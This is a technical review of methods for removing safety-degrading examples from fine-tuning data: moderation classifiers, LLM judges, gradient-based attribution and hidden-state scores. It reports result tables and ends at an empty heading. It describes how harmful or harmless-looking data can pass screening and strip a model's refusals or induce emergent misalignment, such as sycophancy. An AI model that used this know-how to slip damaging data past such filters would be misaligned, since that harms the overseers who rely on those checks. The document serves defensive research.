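In an early test by Qi and colleagues, three moderation tools missed most of the harmful examples. The researchers checked 100 harmful requests and their harmful answers by hand, then ran each tool on the requests and answers separately. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. Perspective API flagged 4 and 17 per cent, and Detoxify 6 and 27 per cent. Even a filter that deleted an example whenever either half was flagged would have caught at most 38 of the 100 using any one of these tools. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the maximum score of 5. This perfect recall is encouraging, but the test included no harmless examples, so it couldn't measure false positives.

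The missed examples could do great damage. After fine-tuning on all 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 91.8 per cent of test requests, up from 1.8 per cent. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data did not stop the job. Ten examples were enough to raise the rate to 88.8 per cent, so a filter that caught 90 of the 100 might have made little difference. However, the training set in this experiment contained only harmful examples. The same 10 would probably have had less effect if they had been mixed into thousands of ordinary examples.

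Pan and colleagues tested newer classifiers on a more realistic mixture. They started with 41,573 ordinary conversations and added 97 harmful examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They also added 127 examples in which a harmful request received a safe response, since developers often include these to make a model safer. A second mixture had 65 harmful examples and 121 safe responses from the XSTest-Response dataset.

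Because so few of the examples were harmful, Pan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. A perfect score has an AUPRC of 1, and a random score on this mixture has an AUPRC of about 0.002.

Training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the model, is an alternative to classifiers. One such method searches for harmful examples by ranking the training data according to how closely each example's gradient aligns with the gradient of a set of known harmful examples. To build that set, Llama Guard flagged fewer than 200 suspicious examples in the training data, and people removed the false alarms. In a comparison that included classifiers, the method's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was up to 7.5 per cent better than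 that of the best existing method. In a separate test on gender bias, which moderation categories cover poorly, the advantage was 44.1 per cent.

The first comparison favours attribution, because the method began with a classifier's findings and people's corrections, while the classifiers worked alone. The paper's definition of recall also counts the confirmed examples among those to be found, so the method's score may include examples that people had already identified. Pan and colleagues report that retraining on the filtered data also made models safer, but their safety tests used only 30 prompts for one mixture and 20 for the other, so one changed answer moved the ASR by 3 to 5 points.

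Attribution did less well in a follow-up benchmark, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *DATE-LM* mixed fewer than 100 harmful examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with safe responses to harmful requests added. The table gives the average AUPRC over three sources of harmful examples. The last two methods use Llama 3.1 8B and a reference set of known harmful examples. LESS is a gradient-based attribution method, and the other compares hidden states.

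| Method | Without safe responses to harmful requests | With them |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |

The safe responses barely affected the two best classifiers, but the scores of LESS and hidden-state similarity both fell by about 40 per cent. Jiao and colleagues found that the attribution methods flagged many refusals as harmful, apparently because the refusals resemble harmful examples in style. A filter that makes this mistake deletes the examples that teach the model to refuse. Pan and colleagues' data also contained safe responses, but their method still outperformed the others, perhaps because its target came from the training data. For openly harmful text, a good classifier seems to be the better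 starting point, and attribution can then extend the search.

Even good classifiers can miss much of the harmful content, depending on the test. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an average recall of only 0.30 across 24 benchmarks and flagged less than 2 per cent of harmless prompts. Further fine-tuning raised recall to between 0.36 and 0.59, but the fine-tuned versions also flagged 13 to 37 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests for excessive caution. These figures are for prompts alone, while complete training examples also include responses, which give a classifier more evidence. Judges also miss harmful text in real conversations. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a judge that applies a written policy. Its recall on ToxicChat was 0.59, which the paper describes as state-of-the-art performance.

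### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even if a classifier removes every harmful example, a problem that Qi and colleagues made widely known. They fine-tuned two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, ordinary instruction datasets that many developers use, then tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had the GPT-4 judge score the responses. The table gives the share of responses with the maximum harmfulness score. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

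| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals into Alpaca helped, but the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was still about 20 to 22 per cent. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) found that ASR also rose after fine-tuning on task-specific data for school maths, sentiment classification or code.

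Qi and colleagues also wrote 10 examples, none with toxic content, that passed every moderation tool they tried and the GPT-4 judge. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of maximally harmful answers from 0 to 87.3 per cent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

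Some harmless examples damage a model's safety much more than others. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LARF, a method for finding them. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmful answer and with a refusal. It then scores a training example by whether the model's hidden state at one layer is closer to its average state for the harmful answers or for the refusals. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples closest to the harmful answers raised its attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5 to 39 per cent. A random 1,000 raised it to 18.5 per cent, and the 1,000 closest to the refusals lowered it to 0.

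Deleting the worst examples had a smaller effect than these extremes suggest. When Li and colleagues removed the worst 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets for coding, medical questions and maths, ASR was 0 to 6 points lower than after random removal.

Li and colleagues state that classifiers such as Llama Guard are not designed to detect this kind of data, but they did not test the claim. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *DataShield*. They used Llama Guard 3 to score every example in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained models on the 1,000 examples it rated most unsafe or the 1,000 it rated safest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests. The last column is for the 1,000 examples rated safest by DataShield, their own method based on hidden states.

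| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Llama Guard's most unsafe | Llama Guard's safest | DataShield's safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 43.75% | 18.75% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 82.5% | 66.75% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 40.25% | 18.75% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 40.75% | 55.25% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 44.25% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
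| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 80.0% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

Llama Guard's ratings were somewhat useful. In five of the six cases, the examples it rated safest did less damage than those it rated most unsafe. But even the examples it rated safest made every model less safe than before fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. This damage was avoidable, since a different 1,000 examples from the same dataset (last column) left almost every model safer than before fine-tuning. The experiment trained models on small selections instead of removing a few examples from the dataset, so it does not show how much ASR would fall if developers used Llama Guard as an ordinary filter.

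Llama Guard 3 also judged the trained models' answers in this experiment. It could recognise the harmful answers that resulted from training, but could not identify the harmless examples that had led to them.

### Why the text does not show the effect

A moderation score depends on the text and the classifier's weights, $\phi$. The damage depends on the weights of the model being trained, $\theta$. Suppose that $h$ is a harmful answer to a test request, and that $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on that answer, summed over its tokens. One small training step on example $i$ then changes the log-probability of the harmful answer by approximately

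$$\Delta \log p_\theta(h) \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot g_h$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the training step also makes the harmful answer more likely. Both gradients depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, and a classifier or judge that reads only the text has no access to $\theta$.

The same text can also affect models differently, but a score based only on the text would be the same for every model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 unfiltered Alpaca examples. ASR on DirectHarm4 rose from 12.75 to 23.75 per cent for Llama 3 8B, but from 9.5 to 61.75 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 11 to 61.75 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

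To find an explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3's hidden states for compliant answers with those for refusals, and called the average difference the compliance direction. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model's hidden states for harmful requests along this direction. These states remained clearly separate from those for harmless requests, which suggests that the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart but had become more likely to comply. If so, the damage comes from teaching the model to answer the user's request, which good training examples are meant to do. Alssum and colleagues instead describe the damage as forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from its safety training. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires any example to contain something that a moderation policy would prohibit.

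Developers could give a judge a rubric of visible features that damaging examples tend to share. Li and colleagues found that responses in the 1,000 Alpaca examples LARF rated most damaging averaged 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for Alpaca as a whole. Between 516 and 872 of these examples answered point by point, compared with about 276 in an average 1,000. But a rule against point-by-point answers would delete more than a quarter of Alpaca and still miss up to half of the examples LARF flagged.

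## Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Developers who have a model's weights can estimate an example's effect on the model from the example's gradient or, with less compute, from the model's hidden states. In principle, both kinds of score can find examples that degrade safety even though their text looks harmless.

### One training step

The dot-product formula given earlier for one harmful answer is a special case of a more general estimate. The target quantity, $S$, can be any measurement of the model that changes smoothly with its weights. For safety, $S$ might be the average loss on a set of harmful answers. One training step on example $z$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(z)$. If the step is small, $S$ changes almost in proportion to it:

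$$S(\theta') - S(\theta) \approx \nabla S \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, \nabla S \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

If a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and $\nabla S = (3, -1)$, then an example with the gradient $(2, 1)$ has a dot product of 5 with $\nabla S$, and training on it lowers $S$ by about 0.05. An example with the gradient $(-1, 2)$ has a dot product of −5, so training on it raises $S$ by about 0.05. If $S$ is the loss on harmful answers, the first example makes those answers more likely, and a filter should delete it before the second. The formula also works for other targets, such as the loss on refusals or a measure of how much the model relies on a shortcut.

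This estimate holds for one step from one set of weights, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. TracIn, a method from 2020, deals with this by saving copies of the model during training and adding up the estimates:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla S(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_k; z)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th saved copy and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at that point. The drawback for filtering is that developers have to train on the uncleaned data once before they can score it.

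Influence functions, which come from statistics, answer a slightly different question: how would $S$ change in the finished model if one example had counted for a little more? Suppose that training has minimised the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$. At the minimum the total gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero when the weight $w_m$ of example $m$ changes. This gives the equation $H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_m} + \nabla\ell(z_m) = 0$, in which $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving it for the change in the weights gives

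$$\frac{dS}{dw_m} = -\nabla S^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_m)$$

Deleting the example lowers $w_m$ from 1 to 0, so it changes $S$ by roughly the opposite amount. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the dot product above.

The Hessian can change which example looks worse. Let $\nabla S = (1, 1)$, and let two examples have the gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their dot products with $\nabla S$ are 2 and 1, so the first example scores higher. But if the curvature of the total loss is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature gives 0.2 and 1, and the order reverses. Deleting the first example would hardly move the first weight, because the loss on the rest of the data curves sharply along it.

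Nobody can invert the Hessian of a language model exactly, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. EK-FAC may be only a small improvement over comparing gradients directly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered data by EK-FAC scores and by the cosine similarity of gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. When they retrained models on the filtered data, EK-FAC did only slightly better. Influence functions also assume that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning for a single pass usually stops well before that.

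### Harmful answers and refusals as reference points

Luxi He and colleagues applied the one-step formula to harmless data in 2024. They found that raw dot products favoured short responses, so they scaled every gradient to the same magnitude. They also computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is answering or refusing. Their reference set contained ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer.

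Ranking examples by similarity to the average gradient of those ten answers did not work. The examples with the lowest scores should have been the safest, but training on them did more damage than training on those with the highest. He and colleagues then added a second reference set, made of the same ten requests with safe responses, and scored each example by

$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

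where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the two sets. This is the same as a single dot product with $g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$, so in effect the target is now the gap between the loss on harmful answers and the loss on refusals. Anything that the two sets share, such as the subject of the requests, largely cancels out. The table gives the ASR of Llama 2 7B Chat, which was 0 before fine-tuning, after training on 100 examples chosen with each score.

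| Dataset | Reference set | 100 highest scores | 100 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers and refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The study's best-known result is that 100 harmless examples from Alpaca raised ASR to 71 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a random 100 and 65.8 per cent for 100 openly harmful examples. However, the 71 per cent came from a simpler score, which compared the hidden state at the end of each response with those of the harmful answers. Selecting by gradients gave 66.5 per cent on Alpaca but was more dependable on other datasets. On Dolly, gradients gave 53.3 per cent and hidden states 31.8 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the examples that the hidden-state score ranked most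 harmful gave an ASR of 18.3 per cent, while those it ranked safest gave 47.3 per cent.

He et al. also tested whether the list format common among the damaging examples was itself a cause of the harm. They took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the responses as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate after training rose from 13 to 55.5 per cent, although the content had barely changed, so a content filter would have no basis for treating the two versions differently.

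These experiments trained a model for five passes on only the selected examples. They show that the score can find examples that strongly affect the model, but a developer needs to know what happens after deleting such examples from a large dataset and training on the rest.

### Gradients for a million examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran that test on the 939,343 examples in Tülu 3. Storing a full gradient for every example was impractical. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses each gradient in two stages and computes only part of it.

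The first stage uses the structure of a gradient. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of two vectors: the layer's input, $x_t$, and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, $\delta_t$. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices that shrink them to 32 numbers each, then adds up the products:

$$M = \sum_t \big(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x_t\big)^{\top}$$

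The result is a 32 by 32 matrix, computed without building the full gradient. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, and the score depends only on those.

In the second stage, the algorithm approximates $M$ by the product of just two vectors, $uv^{\top}$. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of a training example and a target example is then

$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$$

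which is exactly the dot product of the two compressed gradients.

The remaining heavy computation is the backward pass, which computes gradients from the model's output back towards its input. SimpleLoRIF runs this pass through only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. Reddy and colleagues chose four by testing how well the similarities predicted which maths questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. The ROC-AUC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two, while six or eight added little. Even with four blocks, the similarities are therefore a fairly weak predictor of what training on an example does.

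They also leave out the Hessian, arguing that a filter needs only to rank examples, not to estimate each effect accurately. This argument is incomplete because the Hessian can also change the ranking. But EK-FAC had only a small advantage in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that leaving out the Hessian did little harm.

### Deleting a fifth of Tülu 3

Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, as the target. They clustered these responses by gradient and scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the nearest cluster's average. They computed all the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs for the whole of Tülu 3. They deleted the highest-scoring 20 per cent, about 188,000 examples, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

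They fine-tuned four models on it and tested them with GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to each harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to comply. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three training runs. Every filter deleted 20 per cent of the data. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, graded each example from 0 to 5 for how unsafe it was.

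| Model | All data | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for every model. For the three small models, its ASR was 7 to 15 points lower than that of random removal. The rate at which models refused harmless requests hardly changed, so the gains did not come from refusing more overall. Scores on maths, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those for the full dataset.

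The abstract's "up to 22%" is a relative reduction. For Qwen, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.7 to 37.0 per cent, or 10.7 points. The improvement was smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several innocent-looking turns. It succeeded on 42 to 47 per cent of requests after training on all the data and on 36 to 43 per cent after training on SafeTulu.

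The comparison with the judge needs care because many of its filter's deletions may have been random. The filter deleted between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of the examples in each of seven quite different maths, code and science sources. Reddy and colleagues attribute the similar rates for maths to the judge's attention to surface content. But the filter broke ties at random, and most examples in these sources probably got a grade of 0. If so, the filter deleted all the examples the judge objected to, then chose at random among the zeros. If it deleted 15.5 per cent of the zeros, the judge would have objected to only about 5 per cent of Tülu 3, and nearly three-quarters of the deletions would have been random.

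A test with different amounts of deletion fits this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it deleted 10 per cent of examples, which gave an ASR of 35.0 per cent. Deleting the same share by gradient score gave a slightly lower ASR of 33.7 per cent. With the gradient score, deleting more examples continued to help up to 20 per cent, where ASR fell to 30.3 per cent. Deleting 40 per cent raised it to 39.0 per cent, no better than using no filter.

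The gradient score deleted some safety training data. It removed 39 per cent of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41 per cent of those from WildGuardMix, two sources of training data about harmful requests. One deleted example was a request to share illegal pornography, answered with "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." The attribution methods in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark made the same mistake. A second reference set of refusals helped He and colleagues and might also help SimpleLoRIF, whose target contains only unsafe responses. He and colleagues' two-reference score did worse than SafeTulu on all four models, but the two methods differ in several other ways, including the use of clusters, so the comparison does not show whether adding refusals to SimpleLoRIF would improve it.

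### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model broadly harmful, is a harder test for gradients. Models trained on code with security holes may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples. They scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful, non-coding answers from a model already fine-tuned on the insecure set.

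The ROC-AUC was 0.865 with a Mistral model of 24 billion parameters but 0.604, not far above chance, with a Qwen model of 32 billion. The code examples and the procedure were the same, so the strength of the link between the data and the behaviour depends heavily on the model. A developer can't assume that a filter validated on one model will work on another. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the ROC-AUC was 0.247, so a filter would have deleted mainly secure code.

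The signal was also missing before the insecure-code training, which is when a filter would need it. With the original models, the AUCs were 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. Part of the later signal may not concern harm, because the fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples and never on the secure ones, which could by itself make the two sets of gradients differ. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain without the flagged code, so the AUCs are evidence of a connection but don't show that the filter works.

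Paulo and colleagues did retrain. They first fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, collected its answers to 44 unrelated or loosely related questions, and had a judge grade each answer. Their target gradient contrasts the misaligned answers to each question with the better ones. About 45 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Retraining without the most influential 20 per cent of the examples lowered this to about 40 per cent, while retraining without the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. Deleting examples at random made little difference, as did deleting those that the classifier WildGuard scored as most harmful.

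All of those examples were bad advice, so WildGuard had no good advice to distinguish them from. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. Some bad examples evidently matter more than others, and a classifier trained to recognise bad advice isn't trained to rank them by influence. When Paulo and colleagues had a language model grade the examples for traits such as overconfidence and obvious wrongness, the grades explained only part of the influence. But training a model on only the least influential examples still made it misaligned.

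### From gradients to hidden states

Hidden-state scores need no backward pass, which makes them cheaper, and they can be derived from the gradient formula. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start by choosing a direction $v$ in the hidden states of one layer, such as a direction that separates flattering answers from frank ones. The target is $S = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $a$ is the hidden state, so $S$ measures how strongly the trait appears on a test input. By the chain rule, both gradients in the one-step formula pass through the hidden state:

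$$S(\theta') - S(\theta) \approx -\eta\, v^{\top} J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

Here each $J$ is a matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights, and $\nabla_a \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss at the hidden state. Replacing the product of the two matrices with the identity leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a\ell(z)$. One more approximation removes this last gradient. Training on a response should push the hidden state away from its value for the model's own response, $\hat{y}$, and towards its value for the training response, $y$, so the score becomes

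$$s(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, \hat{y})\big]$$

These are drastic simplifications, so the derivation suggests why the score might work but does not prove that it does.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, introduced this score, called the projection difference, to find data that would give a model an unwanted trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a description of the trait in words to build a persona vector. From this description, they automatically obtain the model's hidden states with and without the trait, average each set, and subtract one average from the other.

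The second term lets the score flag an example that a judge would pass. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the training response warmly praises its strengths. A judge looking for sycophancy may see nothing wrong, because some plans deserve praise. But if the model itself would have mentioned two serious risks, the training response lies further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, and the example gets a high score. The same response would score near zero for a model that already answers that way, since training on it would change that model little.

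An even faster version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response and scores an example by $v \cdot a(x, y)$. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues found that the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, and influence functions 1,161, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

Their retraining experiments mixed good data with four kinds of bad data and tried to remove the examples that made the model "evil", as graded by a judge. The shortcut, projection, did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. It did badly on flawed maths solutions, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil in the model's hidden states, even if training on it makes the model more evil. The most reliable method in these tests kept the direction $v$ as its target but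 used full gradients and the Hessian, and it took as long as ordinary influence functions.

The version that takes less compute worked well enough on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on only the 5 per cent of the data that the vector filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Both scores are low, since the scale runs to 100.

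### DataShield and SEAL

DataShield, whose choice of safe examples did much better than Llama Guard's, scores examples by a projection difference along the compliance direction described earlier. Zhang and colleagues compute this direction, $v_l$, at every layer $l$ from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each response.

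They then have to choose a layer. For each one, they measure how much of the variation along the compliance direction comes from the difference between the two groups, as opposed to differences within them:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^{\top} B_l\, v_l}{v_l^{\top} (B_l + W_l)\, v_l}$$

where $B_l$ and $W_l$ measure the spread between and within the groups. A value near 1 means that the layer separates compliance from refusal cleanly. The highest values were at layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. At that layer, DataShield scores each training example by how much further its response lies along the compliance direction than the model's own response.

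Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut on datasets with both complying and refusing responses, and found that a dataset's average score correlated strongly with GPT-4's compliance ratings ($r > 0.9$). But telling a refusal from an eager "Absolutely!" is much easier than ranking thousands of ordinary answers, so retraining is the more useful test.

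For that test, they took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, deleted the 20 per cent that each method rated most dangerous, and trained on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | He and colleagues' score | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 16.25% | 15.0% | 14.25% |
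| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 66.75% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% | 55.25% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

DataShield came first every time, but models trained on filtered Dolly data still complied with about half of the harmful requests or more. The experiment has no random-removal control. This matters because LARF did much less well in its own developers' tests, beating random removal by at most 6 points. At least one entry in the table is probably wrong, because Zhang and colleagues list identical results on all three safety tests for Llama 3 trained on Dolly filtered with He and colleagues' score and for Qwen2.5 trained on unfiltered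 Dolly.

The DataShield experiments did not measure whether the filtered models remained as useful. The examples that DataShield rates as dangerous are mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while those it rates as safe are mostly classification and questions about a given passage. Using this score to delete a fifth of the data could therefore make a model worse at the open-ended tasks that many users want it for.

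SEAL, a method from 2025, learns the example weights instead of calculating a score from a formula. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning with weighted examples. The outer problem is to find the weights that give the fine-tuned model the lowest loss on a set of safe responses. The derivative of that loss with respect to $w_i$ is the influence function from earlier, with $L_{\text{safe}}$ as the target. SEAL avoids computing the Hessian by training two models, one for the task alone and one for both the task and safety, and comparing their losses on each example. If the second model's loss is much higher than the first's, the example conflicts with safety, and SEAL ranks it lower.

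### Cost, noise and the choice of target

But SEAL takes a lot of computing time. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples with an 8-billion-parameter model, SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs, He and colleagues' gradient score took 3.5 hours on one, DataShield took half an hour, and LARF took ten minutes. Computing time also depends on the size of the scoring model. At DataShield's speed, ranking all of Tülu 3 would take about 47 hours on one GPU. SimpleLoRIF took about 8 GPU-hours because it took its gradients from a model less than a tenth the size, though it also ran on faster hardware.

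Reusing one model's scores for another works only if the scores are valid for both. They seem to transfer reasonably well for a general loss of safety. SafeTulu helped models from three families, and the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues picked using Llama 2's gradients raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 43 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for random examples. Scores transfer poorly for emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career advice. Scores from the same model trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, which is a rough limit on how far the exact ranking can be trusted. The similarities can also be tiny. In He and colleagues' data, the average cosine similarity with the harmful gradients was 0.05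 for lists, 0.01 for school maths and −0.04 for random examples.

Hidden-state scores can also beat gradients in a realistic setting. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, which complied with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model had learned this from preference training on 378,000 examples, each pairing an accepted response with a rejected one. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden states between the model's answers after and before this training, then looked for training pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, more than a gradient method or a GPT-5-mini judge did. Scoring cost about $30, against $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. But the other two methods did better with the smallest deletion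 tried, and many of the top-ranked pairs contained openly objectionable requests that a careful reader would also have caught.

Goodfire could target its score at a specific bad behaviour because that behaviour had already appeared. A developer who filters before training has to guess what to look for, and the guess affects what the filter finds. When He and colleagues used illegal activities as the reference set, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples were requests for lists. When they used hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit conversions.

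Persona vectors have the same problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training text that teach the same false facts, using vectors for eight traits to look for signs of the misalignment that one kind might cause. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds on all seven facts tested, and the researchers did not consider sycophancy a clean sign of misalignment. The suspect text tended to score lower than the other on the vectors for evil and callousness, so a filter for either trait would have tended to delete the wrong text.

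## Choosing how much to remove and checking the result

A score only ranks the examples, and developers still have to decide where to cut. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful, and a threshold gives a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The filter deletes 95 harmful examples and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Five harmful examples stay among the 9,410 that remain. With $N$ examples, $H$ of them harmful, a recall of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $f$, the two costs are

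$$\text{harmful examples left} = (1-r)\,H, \qquad \text{clean examples lost} = f\,(N-H)$$

If the developers instead deleted a fixed 20 per cent of the data, even a perfect ranking would lose 1,900 clean examples, because only 100 of the 2,000 deleted examples could be harmful. Compared with the threshold above, the fixed cut deletes at least 1,405 more clean examples and catches at most 5 more harmful ones. If the dataset had 3,000 harmful examples, the same cut would leave at least 1,000 of them. A fixed share therefore makes sense only if the developers know roughly how much of the data is bad.

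The usual share of data to remove is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues deleted 20 per cent because earlier studies had, and some of their filtered models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. The best share also depends on the score used to rank examples. For Reddy and colleagues, it was 10 per cent with an LLM judge and 20 per cent with their gradient score. Deleting 40 per cent with the judge raised the attack success rate to 43 per cent, from 38 per cent with no filter. They suggest that once the damaging examples are gone, further filtering starts to remove data that supports safety.

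### GradShield's score

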